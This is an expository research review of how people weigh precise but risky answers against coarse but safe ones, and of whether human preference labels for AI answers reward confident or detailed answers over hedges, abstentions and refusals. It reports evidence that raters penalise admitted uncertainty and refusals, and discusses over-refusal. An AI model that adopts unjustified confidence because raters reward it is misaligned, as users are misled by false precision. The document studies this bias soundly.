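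In their first experiment, Goldsmith and colleagues had 40 students answer 40 questions at two levels of precision. For example, the students gave both a 3-year range and a 10-year range for when Boris Becker last won the men's singles at Wimbledon. They then imagined testifying as expert witnesses before a government committee and picked one of their two answers to each question. They chose the more precise answer 41% of the time. The more precise answers were right 32% of the time, the less precise ones 75%, and the ones the students chose 59%.

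The students chose fairly sensibly. The fine answers they kept were right 50% of the time, compared with 21% for those they passed over. In a second experiment, 32 students also rated their confidence, and confidence in the fine answer alone predicted 81% of the choices. Students gave the fine answer if they were sure enough of it and otherwise gave the coarse one.

When the students were equally confident in a fine answer and a coarse one, the coarse answer was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right. A speaker who relies on confidence to choose between them will therefore choose the fine answer too often, even without trying to impress anyone.

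In the third experiment, students earned one shekel for a correct coarse answer and lost one for any wrong answer. A correct fine answer earned five shekels on half of the questions and two on the others. The higher reward lowered the confidence that students required before giving a fine answer, from 74% to 58%, and the share of fine answers rose from 19% to 29%.

The students should probably have given more fine answers. If p is the chance that the fine answer is right and c the chance that the coarse one is, the expected payments on the five-shekel questions are 6p − 1 and 2c − 1, so the fine answer is the better bet whenever p is more than a third of c. Across the experiment, students put these chances at 35% and 60% on average, which made the fine answer much the better bet on a typical five-shekel question. Yet they chose it less than a third of the time. The certain penalty for every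 error may have made them cautious, or they may have found a rough confidence threshold easier to use than a comparison of expected payments.

Yaniv and Foster cite a study by Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) in which people erred by being too precise. Participants read a description of a person and often predicted a narrow category, such as the physics department, even though "natural sciences" had to be at least as likely. In one version, the broad category would also have earned them more. They may have been judging how much the person resembled a physicist instead of how likely each answer was.

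Ackerman and Goldsmith proposed that speakers want their answers to be informative enough, as well as being sure enough of them. If speakers cared only about being sure, someone with no idea how many countries there are in Africa would say "between 5 and 200". On their account, someone who knows too little to meet both standards has to break one of them.

To test this, they asked 24 students 20 moderately hard questions and 20 very hard ones, and told them to be as helpful as possible to a friend. The students' average confidence was 71% on the moderate questions and 60% on the very hard ones, although they could have kept it the same by giving wider answers to the harder questions. Their answers were right 63% and 37% of the time, respectively.

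The researchers then used each student's pattern of ratings to estimate how confident the student normally had to be to give an answer. This threshold averaged 69%. On the very hard questions, 45% of answers fell below the student's own threshold, compared with 27% on the moderate ones. Another way of estimating the threshold gave 56% and 35%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but by both methods, students gave more answers they doubted when they knew less.

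Harder questions might differ from easier ones in other ways, so a second experiment used only very hard questions. Another 24 students first read short texts that happened to contain the answers to half of the questions. Again, 45% of the students' answers fell below the threshold when they hadn't seen the information, compared with 25% when they had.

Letting students say "don't know" removed much of the problem. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with this option, only 20% of answers to the very hard questions and 15% of those to the moderate ones fell below the threshold. Some doubtful answers remained, perhaps because admitting ignorance too often is embarrassing. Still, the drop suggests that many over-precise answers come from people who feel they have to say something and don't want to say something useless.

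### Confident witnesses who turn out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested whether confidence still helps speakers after listeners discover a mistake. In one of their two experiments, participants considered two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but favoured the less confident one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

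In a follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), two witnesses gave opposing accounts of a car accident. Both made the same mistake about something unrelated to the accident, but only the first had claimed to be sure, so the mistake showed that the first witness's confidence was unreliable. The study found that whom people believed depended on whether a witness's confidence was justified, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

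This reasoning takes some sophistication. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy to judge speakers. Only the adults put less trust in speakers whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

The witness experiments varied confidence rather than precision, but the penalty resembles the one in Yaniv and Foster's model, where the same error counts for more when the speaker claimed more precision. This penalty doesn't always outweigh the benefits of precision. Most people still preferred the narrow UN estimate after learning that it was wrong. The two witnesses had made the same mistake and differed mainly in confidence, whereas the two UN estimates also differed greatly in usefulness.

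Competition may also weaken the penalty. According to Crossing Wall Street, buyers in the later rounds of the advice market tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confident advisers was stronger.

### Uncertain advice from a confident adviser

People can dislike an unsure adviser without disliking an uncertain answer. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested these reactions separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. They varied whether advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think" or just made a prediction, and separately varied the prediction itself. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of uncertain predictions from basketball and baseball, including a range of 197 to 217 total points, a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win,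 and that the Cubs were "more likely" to win.

Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they weren't sure. They didn't penalise advisers for using ranges, percentages or "more likely", and sometimes rated them higher than advisers who made definite predictions. When they chose directly between two advisers, most tended to prefer the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception was "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

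The range is a coarse answer, while "probably" and "I am not sure" are hedges, so these results are good evidence that people treat the two differently. They also show that people don't always prefer the more precise answer when they can't check it, since participants gave their ratings before the games had finished. However, the range was only about 20 points wide, so it still gave a useful idea of the score. Participants might have rated a range of 50 to 400 much lower.

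The findings conflict less with those about financial advisers than they seem to. According to INSEAD Knowledge, participants in the 2018 studies liked probabilities such as 73% or 85% more than ones close to 50%. The overconfident stock adviser also gave probabilities, but more extreme ones. People may be happy to hear that the future is uncertain and still prefer the adviser who seems better able to predict it.

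People may also be more tolerant of ranges for a basketball score than for a birthday. Rude (2023) proposes that the conflicting results depend on what kind of uncertainty people think they face. A sensible expert gives a range when the outcome is partly random, but a range may look like ignorance when the answer is a fact that someone could know. If this hypothesis is right, studies that use sports predictions overestimate how readily people accept coarse answers to questions about history or science.

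An adviser can also give both a precise answer and a range. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies, mostly about sports, with 17,615 participants. People first made their own forecasts and then saw an adviser's best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether their own forecast or the adviser's would determine their bonus.

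In all but one study, participants followed the advice at least slightly more often when it came with a range, although not every difference was statistically significant. Knowing how well the adviser had done before made no difference. The researchers suggest that people may use the range to check their own forecasts, and defer to the adviser when theirs fall outside it. But these studies don't show that people would accept a range in place of a best guess, because everyone saw the best guess.

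### When precision helps the speaker

A speaker who knows the answer usually does better to be precise, whether or not the listener can check. Precision is riskier for a speaker who is unsure. If the listener can check before judging, they may judge a wrong detail more harshly than a coarse answer. If the listener can't check, a precise answer makes the speaker look knowledgeable whether it is right or wrong, and the main risk is that an obviously implausible detail reveals that the speaker is guessing. Even when the listener can't check, a confident answer that is only moderately coarse may do just as well.

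An error discovered after the listener has chosen affects only how people treat the speaker next time, so the threat of being found out is strongest for witnesses and advisers whom the same people will consult again. Raters of AI answers usually choose within minutes. If they miss a wrong date and prefer the answer containing it, the preference label still favours that answer, even if somebody spots the mistake a month later.

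## How much precision should a rater give up for accuracy?

A rater who chooses a false but precise answer over a true but coarse one may or may not be biased, depending on how much the extra precision is worth and how much harm the error does. Statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed formulas for weighing precision against error. These formulas give different results for the United Nations question and others, mainly because they treat false answers differently.

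### Width plus a fine for missing

The interval score, which Winkler published in 1972, applies to ranges that come with a stated chance of containing the truth, such as 90%. Lower scores are better:

score = width + (2/ε) × distance from the range to the truth.

Here ε is the share of ranges that should miss the truth, which is 0.1 for 90% ranges. The distance is zero if the range contains the truth.

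The factor 2/ε rewards honest ranges. If a forecaster raises the top of a 90% range by one unit, this adds 1 to the score but saves 20 if the truth is higher still. Raising the top is therefore worthwhile as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that this is essentially the only score that rewards such ranges, treats misses above and below alike, and doesn't change when every number shifts by the same amount. The organisers of several large forecasting competitions have used versions of it.

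The table applies the score to Yaniv and Foster's questions about UN membership and education spending. The UN had 159 members, and the two estimates were "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Education spending was $22.5 billion, and the two estimates were "$18 to 20 billion" and "$20 to 40 billion".

| Stated chance of containing the truth | UN, narrow | UN, broad | Education, narrow | Education, broad |
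|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 250 | 12 | 20 |
| 90% | 190 | 250 | 52 | 20 |
| 95% | 370 | 250 | 102 | 20 |

The narrow UN estimate misses by 9, so as a 90% range it scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, which is lower, and therefore better, than the broad estimate's 250. It loses as a 95% range, with the order flipping at about 92.5%, so the large majority who preferred "140 to 150" were not clearly wrong. The majority's choice is harder to defend on the education question, where the narrow estimate wins only if the stated chance is below about 72%. A listener who took both pairs as everyday estimates, right perhaps half the time, should have chosen the narrow one in each case.

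Both UN estimates are poor by this measure. A moderately coarse answer such as "130 to 160" would have scored 30. The interval score also removes an oddity in Yaniv and Foster's model, which could slightly favour "133 to 157" over "131 to 159" when the truth is 159. Under the interval score, "131 to 159" always does better, because moving each end outwards by 2 adds 4 to the width but removes a penalty of 2 × (2/ε), which is more than 4 at any stated chance.

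The interval score can still favour a false answer if it is close enough. If we treat dates as 90% ranges measured in days, "10 March 1879" misses Einstein's birthday by four days and scores about 80, which is better than the 364 or so for "1879". Yona and colleagues give Mark Bils's birthday as 1 December 1958, so ChatGPT's "22 March 1958" was 254 days off and scores about 5,080, far worse than "1958". Favouring a close answer makes sense if the asker wants to work out somebody's age, where four days hardly matter. It makes less sense if the asker is filling in a form that has to match a birth certificate, because any wrong date will fail.

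### Guessing where Latif will go

For many questions, such as which law school a student will choose, there is no useful way to measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine a student, Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Judging by earlier applicants, there is a 38% chance that he will choose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" seems a reasonable guess, and so does "Yale or Harvard", although "Yale" is more likely to be wrong than right.

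They propose that people choose the guess with the highest expected value, where

expected value = P × Jˢ.

P is the chance that the guess is true, and s is the share of possible answers it rules out. J, which is at least 1, represents how much the guesser values informativeness. A false guess is worth nothing.

With J at 5, the values are as follows:

- "Yale" rules out three schools out of four and is worth 0.38 × 5^0.75, or 1.27.
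- "Yale or Harvard" is worth 0.68 × 5^0.5, or 1.52.
- "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" is worth 0.88 × 5^0.25, or 1.32.
- "One of those four" is certain to be true and is worth 1.

"Yale or Harvard" is therefore the best guess, and it stays the best for any J between 2.80 and 10.25. Above 10.25, the best guess is "Yale". Between 1.67 and 2.80, it is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", and below 1.67 the guesser should name all four.

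In a short summary of the paper, Dorst and Mandelkern say that people who make different guesses of this kind aren't making mistakes, because they weigh accuracy against informativeness differently. But some guesses are bad under any weighting. "Harvard" is as informative as "Yale" but less likely to be true. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" has a 70% chance of being true, and replacing NYU with Harvard raises that to 88% without making the guess any broader.

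If this is right, it's hard to show from a single choice between a precise answer and a coarse one that a rater is biased. A rater who prefers "Yale" to "Yale or Harvard" may simply have a high J, which is a problem only if the assistant's users have a lower J. To find an error that doesn't depend on J, a researcher would have to look at pairs where the answers are equally precise or where the rater knows which answer is true.

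The value of a guess also depends on the question. If someone asks whether Latif will go to Yale, the better guess is "no", even though "Yale" is a good guess if they ask where he will go. If someone asks what year Einstein was born, "14 March 1879" rules out no more years than "1879" does. A rater who rewards the extra detail has to assume that the asker wanted more than they asked for.

On Dorst and Mandelkern's account, most people got the UN question wrong. They knew that "140 to 150" was false and therefore worth nothing, and that "50 to 300" was true and therefore worth at least 1, whatever the value of J. The argument for giving all false guesses the same value is that if Latif goes to Stanford, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" both rule out the truth. This seems right for law schools, but it is much less convincing for numbers, where one false answer can be nearer the truth than another.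 Dorst and Mandelkern deliberately leave such cases aside.

### A problem with counting alternatives

The formula also works poorly when there are many possible answers. Skipper's *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* gives the example of a golf tournament that Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning. Phil Mickelson has a 1% chance, and the other players share the remaining 1%. "Woods" looks like a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson", and with J at 5 the formula ranks it higher if there is only one other player. But if there are 157 or more other players, the formula ranks "Woods or Mickelson" higher. It is hard to see why the number of players sharing the last 1% should affect which guess is better.

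The problem is severe for birth dates. Suppose the asker knows only the century in which someone was born. The full date rules out 99.997% of the days and the year rules out 99.0%, so under the formula they are almost equally informative. If a speaker is 40% sure of the day and 90% sure of the year, the full date is the better answer only if J is greater than 10³⁵.

Skipper solves this by replacing the share of answers ruled out with a logarithm, ln(N/n), where N is the number of possible answers and n is the number that the guess leaves open. Doubling n always reduces the value of a true guess by the same factor, much as doubling the width of a range always adds the same penalty in Yaniv and Foster's model. In the birth-date example, the full date becomes the better answer once J exceeds about 1.15, whether the asker started with a century or a millennium in mind.

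Dorst and Mandelkern think a guesser should be free to name any number of the likeliest candidates, but Skipper's version doesn't always allow this. If three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no value of J makes it best to name exactly the top two. That seems a minor drawback for comparing a date with a year.

### If someone asks for 90%

The guessing account could also explain why the ranges people were supposed to be 95% sure of contained the truth only 43% of the time. Perhaps participants gave their best guesses, as they would in conversation, instead of the very wide ranges the experimenters wanted.

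One objection is that people should do what they are asked. Someone who understands a request for a 90% range but gives a range they are only 60% sure of has answered the wrong question, even though it may well be sensible to tell a friend that dinner will be at "about half past five" rather than "between five and eight".

One argument is that experimenters seldom give people a good reason to comply when asked for ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time. If experimenters pay for every range that contains the truth, participants should make their ranges enormous. If they pay for an overall success rate of 90%, participants can give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certainly wrong. Another argument is that people have an ingrained habit of balancing accuracy against informativeness, which usually works well, so suspending it for an unusual request may not be worth the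 effort.

The first reply is only partly right, because the interval score is a workable way to reward honest ranges. However, Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the score rewards people for giving a range that the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and that in most realistic settings no score can reliably get people to state the narrowest range they are 90% sure of. These two ranges are the same when someone's beliefs form a symmetrical bell curve, but differ when the beliefs are lopsided, as they might be about a person's income.

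Krawczyk (2011), in *Overconfident for real?*, tested a payment scheme of this kind. Participants paid under it gave wider ranges than a control group, and more of their ranges contained the truth. The payments had a stronger effect than feedback or an explicit warning. Krawczyk concludes that people's ranges are too narrow partly because they don't think hard enough. The result also fits the guessing account, since people should give wider ranges when wider ranges earn more. Even so, participants in ordinary studies could probably follow the instruction better than they do.

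If the instructions put truthfulness first, a rater makes an error by picking a date they believe is false, even if that choice would be natural in conversation.

### Marking an answer by its level

Yona and colleagues needed a way to mark models' answers to factual questions, so they proposed a measure called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". Each question comes with a list of correct answers in order from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer's accuracy is 1 if it matches anything on the list and 0 otherwise. Its informativeness is

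e^(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is the answer's position on the list and λ sets how quickly the value falls. With λ at 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. A wrong answer scores 0 for informativeness, and so does "I don't know".

An answer's position on a list only roughly indicates how much it tells the asker. If the list for a birthday has only two entries, the day and the year, the year scores 0.61. Adding the month lowers the year's score to 0.37, although the asker learns just as much from the year as before. The order can also be wrong, since a language model wrote the lists. In a manual check of 124 questions, Yona and colleagues found problems with the ordering in 9% of cases. One list put "a public university" ahead of "a public university in Utah".

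Yona and colleagues report accuracy and informativeness separately and don't say how to trade one for the other. But informativeness can serve as a standard by itself, because a false answer scores zero. If a speaker is 40% sure of the day and 90% sure of the year, the full date has an expected score of 0.40. With the year second on the list and λ at 0.5, a correct year scores 0.61, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55. The full date has the higher expected score only when λ is above 0.81.

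But on this standard, saying "I don't know" is never better than guessing, because wrong answers aren't penalized. A speaker with a 1% chance of getting the day right should still guess if the only alternative is silence. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula has the same consequence, though this is less of a fault in their case because they study what to guess, not whether to guess.

### Adding a penalty for being wrong

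*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, which appeared in November 2026, measures informativeness more carefully and makes errors cost something. Its main subject is how to train models to give coarser answers when they are unsure, but the measure can also be applied to raters' choices. For dates, the value of a correct answer is

G = ln(W₀/W) / ln(W₀/W_day).

W₀ is the period the asker already knows the date falls in, which the researchers set at 1,000 years. W is the period the answer leaves open, and W_day is a single day. The value is therefore 1 for a correct day, 0.73 for a month, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century. For places, the researchers count how many of 1,092 cities an answer leaves open, which gives a country a value of 0.51 and a continent 0.18.

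An answer's utility is G if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is an abstention. For the speaker who is 40% sure of the day and 90% sure of the year, the expected utilities are

full date: 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.20

year only: 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.39.

The year is clearly the best answer, and the full date is worse than saying nothing.

With a penalty of 1, a speaker should be at least 50% sure of a full date before preferring it to "I don't know". The threshold is 65% for a year and 85% for a century. Coarser answers need more certainty because they are worth less when correct, so a smaller risk of error cancels the benefit.

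These values depend on the 1,000-year starting period. Most people who ask about Einstein already know roughly when he lived. If they can place his birth within a century, the year is worth only 0.44, because they learn less from it. The full date is still worth 1, so the standard favours precise answers somewhat more. A rater who knows more than the asker could easily undervalue a coarse answer for this reason.

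### How much does an error cost?

There is no particular reason for the penalty for a wrong answer to equal the reward for a correct full date. In the 40% and 90% example, the year is the better answer whatever the penalty. Even with no penalty, the year is worth 0.49 and the full date 0.40. If the penalty is below about 0.67, the full date is better than abstaining but still worse than the year.

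The penalty matters more when the speaker is surer of the day. Suppose the chances are 60% for the day and 90% for the year:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Full date | Year only | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | Full date |
| 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | About equal |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | Year only |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.09 | Year only |
| 6 | −1.80 | −0.11 | "I don't know" |

The choice between the date and the year comes down to one comparison. With a penalty of c, the full date is better if

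P(day right) / P(year right) > (0.54 + c) / (1 + c).

The left-hand side is the chance that the day is right if the year is. It is 67% in this example and 44% in the earlier one. The right-hand side is 54% with no penalty, 77% with a penalty of 1 and 91% with a penalty of 4. It approaches 100% as the penalty grows, so with a very large penalty a speaker should add the day only when doing so adds almost no risk.

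Giving accuracy absolute priority over precision can produce silly results. In a separate comparison, the researchers ranked any correct answer above an abstention and any abstention above a wrong answer, and compared precision only when both answers were correct. They included generic replies, such as "an author", that anyone could give from the question alone. On the questions they tested, these replies won more often than they lost against every model, with or without the special training.

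Setting the penalty at zero can also change which model looks better. For Qwen3.5-9B, one of the four models in the study, training raised the average utility of answers about dates from 0.20 to 0.38 when the penalty was 1. With no penalty, training lowered it slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57. Which answers someone should prefer therefore depends on how harmful they think errors are.

The right penalty depends on how the asker will use the answer. In a quiz that scores wrong answers the same as blanks, the penalty is zero. For a biographer, a correct date might save ten minutes of searching, while a wrong one might take forty minutes to fix after the book has gone to proof, so the penalty is 4. If the biographer checks every date anyway, the penalty could be close to zero, because even a wrong date gives them something to check.

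A fixed penalty also doesn't account for how much of a wrong answer is right. "10 March 1879" and "10 March 1650" both score −1, although the first would let someone correctly work out how old Einstein was in 1905. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed penalty doesn't account for such differences between situations.

A rater who sees only the question "When was Albert Einstein born?" can't tell what the asker will do with the answer. Two careful raters could agree on how likely each answer is to be true and still choose differently, because one imagines that the asker is a quiz player and the other imagines a biographer.

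## What do existing preference labels reward?

People who label AI answers usually prefer answers that commit to a claim over those that hedge or decline to answer. They also prefer answers with fewer errors, but only serious errors make much difference. There is much less evidence on whether they prefer precision, because researchers have mostly studied how confident, cautious or long the preferred answers were, and rarely how far those answers narrowed the possibilities.

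In most of the studies, researchers take pairs of answers that people have already compared, find a trait that one answer has more of, and work out how often that answer won. They report results in different units, but nearly all the results convert to a win rate, where 50% means the trait made no difference.

### Finding traits without choosing them first

For their automatic search, Movva and colleagues converted each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild its input from a few features. Each dataset had 32 possible features, and a typical pair used four. Using only a few features per pair encourages each one to correspond to a single recognisable difference, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs.

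A language model read five pairs of answers in which an ingredient was especially strong and wrote a short description of the difference. A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if the results matched the ingredient's strength better than chance. The researchers did not show either model which answers had won.

Longer answers often win, so a trait could look popular merely because the answers that have it are longer. To separate the two, the researchers fitted the equation

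P(A wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·d),

where z is how much more of the trait answer A has than answer B, d is the difference in their word counts, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the labels. If b is above zero, the trait predicts winning even among answers of the same length. The researchers express the effect as a change in win rate between having more of the trait and having less. A change of −14 points therefore means that, in an otherwise even match, the answer with the trait wins about 43% of the time and the other answer 57%.

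These are the results that bear most directly on commitment:

| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct, specific answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Answer depends on preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |
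| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The Reddit data consists of human-written comments, with upvotes in place of labels. Annotators labeled the other three datasets.

On average, the traits captured 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they captured only 30%, so the list is missing most of what that dataset's raters responded to. Because Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, "definitive" in this table usually describes advice or an opinion, and seldom a date or a name.

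### Hedged and definite answers

PRISM raters marked down both uncertainty and definitive opinions. They also marked down answers that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic, by 14 points. PRISM's organisers had encouraged people to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, and the raters seem to have wanted the model to engage with the subject without taking sides. In Community Alignment, many people asked for advice, so "it depends on your circumstances" was often a reasonable answer, and saying it neither helped nor hurt a response's chances of being preferred.

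Some of these traits also combine hedging with something else. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, answers that were definitive instead of "hedging or refusing" gained 9 points, while answers with hedging and tentative language instead of assertive statements gained 3. Neither effect is large, and only 7 of the dataset's 16 traits had a significant effect, so the second result may well be noise. But it suggests that the first gain came more from avoiding refusals than from avoiding words like "probably".

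*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched directly for hedging phrases in four datasets used to train a public reward model: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and its summaries with human feedback, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and a synthetic set of paired instructions. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a text with a hedge was the chosen one about 47% of the time.

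Raters showed no preference for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". These appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so about 48% of the texts containing them were chosen. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those that expressed certainty, but they preferred plain texts to those that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but have no corresponding bias towards certainty.

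In another experiment, they showed 25 people difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. A plain statement may already sound confident, which would explain why "I'm certain" adds nothing.

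The penalty for hedging is less clearly a bias. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. If hedged answers in the preference datasets were also less accurate on average, raters may have rejected them for good reason. The dataset analysis didn't account for accuracy or length. Longer answers are more likely to win and more likely to contain a hedge, so length could have hidden part of the penalty.

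More recent studies have measured confidence by having a language model compare the answers. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits, or whether the trait was irrelevant. They applied this to 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, to about 8,000 from PRISM, and to 10,000 from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts labelled every pair. They report agreement between the trait and the labels on a scale from −1 to 1, which converts into these win rates:

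| The answer that… | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | 62% | 65% | 61% |
| admits more limitations or uncertainty | 41% | 53% | 48% |
| refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |
| is wordier | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| gives more examples | 62% | 75% | 70% |
| is more factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |

The win rates leave out pairs for which Gemini marked a trait as irrelevant. Unlike the results from Movva and colleagues, they aren't adjusted for length. Gemini tended to mark the same answers as more confident, wordier and having more examples, so some of the advantage of confident answers probably comes from those other traits.

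Raters in all three datasets preferred confident answers by similar margins, but only the Arena users clearly disliked admissions of uncertainty. The two rows can differ because an answer can be less confident than its rival without containing any hedges.

Confidence is also hard to judge. When two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of answers, they agreed on which was more confident in only 67% of the cases where both saw a difference. Language models disagree too. Gemini rated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat as slightly less confident than those of the older GPT-4o, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as considerably more confident.

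*The State of HUMAINE*, by Prolific, is the largest recent study and finds a smaller effect in the same direction as the others. It analyses about 50,000 votes, collected up to June 2026 from some 23,700 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants talked with two anonymous models about whatever they liked and then chose the better one. Prolific sells the services of human raters, so it has a commercial interest in their judgment looking good.

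A language model scored the conversations on 14 features, including calibration, meaning how well justified an answer's expressed confidence was. An answer that was one standard deviation better calibrated had 0.91 times the odds of winning, so it would win an otherwise even match about 48% of the time. Prolific interprets this as a penalty for appropriate hedging and a reward for unfounded certainty. That is plausible, but the score mixes how confident an answer sounds with whether that confidence is justified, and a language model may not measure the second accurately.

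### Refusals and admitted limits

Raters often reject refusals much more strongly than hedges, but many of those refusals have nothing to do with whether the model knows the answer. In Movva and colleagues' analysis of the Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect they found there. In the examples with the strongest scores, one model had typically declined to write something sexual or otherwise toxic and the other had written it. A user who votes for the second answer evidently wanted the content, but the vote doesn't show how that user would react to "I don't know when Mark Bils was born".

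The preference can also reverse. HH-RLHF's raters marked answers down 14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests, and in MultiPref, refusals won slightly more often than they lost. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection designed to elicit harmful answers, so raters probably wanted some of the refusals.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Arena votes, estimated how much users liked each of 29 properties in different kinds of conversation. One of these, "admit limits", is somewhat closer to abstention. It was among the three least popular properties for all nine groups of questions that the paper highlights. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests and casual conversation, where a model that admits its limits is often just saying that it is an AI and has no opinions. But admitting limits also ranked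 near the bottom for questions that called for knowledge, where it is more likely to mean that the model doesn't know.

People behave differently when they answer questions themselves. Ackerman and Goldsmith's students chose "don't know" for more than a third of the questions when they had the option. People may be more willing to give that answer than to receive it, especially when another answer is shown beside it.

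### Length and detail

The older results suggest that raters like long answers. In Li and colleagues' analysis, length was the most popular property in casual conversation. It came second for knowledge questions and for advice, where rich information came first. In the three datasets that Findeis and colleagues studied, the wordier answer won 58% to 68% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Prolific found no preference for more verbose answers. One standard deviation more verbosity multiplied the odds of winning by 0.96, for a win rate of 49%. A one standard deviation increase in how well an answer achieved the user's goal multiplied the odds by 1.28, for a win rate of 56%. Participants complained about "walls of text" from some of the same models they praised for being thorough.

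The raters or the answers may have changed. Assistants could have become so wordy by 2026 that a longer answer no longer signalled more content. The measures also differ. Li and colleagues counted words, while Prolific used a language model to score verbosity, which may penalise needless words more than length itself.

None of these measures isolates vague padding, though Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgments on it directly. "Rich information" also doesn't measure how precise an answer is. "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany and later moved to Switzerland" is richer than "14 March 1879", but it gives a less precise date.

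### What the labels show about grain

In Movva and colleagues' results, the trait closest to low precision appears in the Reddit data, where answers that left out measurements, exact data and external links gained 7 points. Reddit users may prefer less precise answers, but they might also dislike links for other reasons. People on Reddit also often want sympathy or a story, which is consistent with the 10-point gain for answers that offered anecdotes or encouragement in place of concrete guidance.

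Several other traits describe how concrete an answer's advice is. Specific, actionable details gained 6 points in HH-RLHF, and a specific tactic or example gained 1 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Concrete, actionable advice made no difference on Reddit and lost 1 point in PRISM. The largest gain was in Community Alignment, where direct answers with practical suggestions gained 36 points. The alternative there was an answer that turned the question into an ethical or philosophical discussion, so raters may have been rewarding relevance more than detail.

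These effects are mostly smaller than those for hedging and refusing, which suggests that raters care more about whether an answer commits to something than about how specific it is. The comparison is rough, though. Advice to "run for 20 minutes on Tuesdays" is more specific than advice to "exercise more", but it carries no obvious extra risk of error because neither is true or false in the way a birth date is. A rater who is indifferent to detail in advice might still care about it in a date.

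Findeis and colleagues didn't include level of detail among their 40 traits. They noticed the gap when they ran two other automatic trait-finding tools on 1,000 MultiPref pairs. One tool identified "provides more detailed explanations" as a trait experts preferred, and the other returned "specificity" as a dimension worth measuring for non-experts. Both results make it more likely that detail matters to raters, but neither separates the effect of detail from that of length.

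Explanations of this kind also call for caution. Prolific had a language model look at people's choices and suggest reasons for them, such as committing to a recommendation and citing named sources. A model then scored the conversations on these features without being shown the winner, and adding the scores made predictions of the winner 1.4 percentage points less accurate. The reasons had sounded convincing mainly because the model that suggested them had seen the outcome.

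### Different raters, different rewards

Arena and Reddit users tend to reward informality and flippant jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment tend to mark them down. Users and annotators divide less neatly on commitment. Arena users, Reddit users and HH-RLHF's annotators all favoured it, while PRISM's annotators objected to definitive opinions. But these groups also saw different questions and answers, so the contrast may have little to do with the raters themselves.

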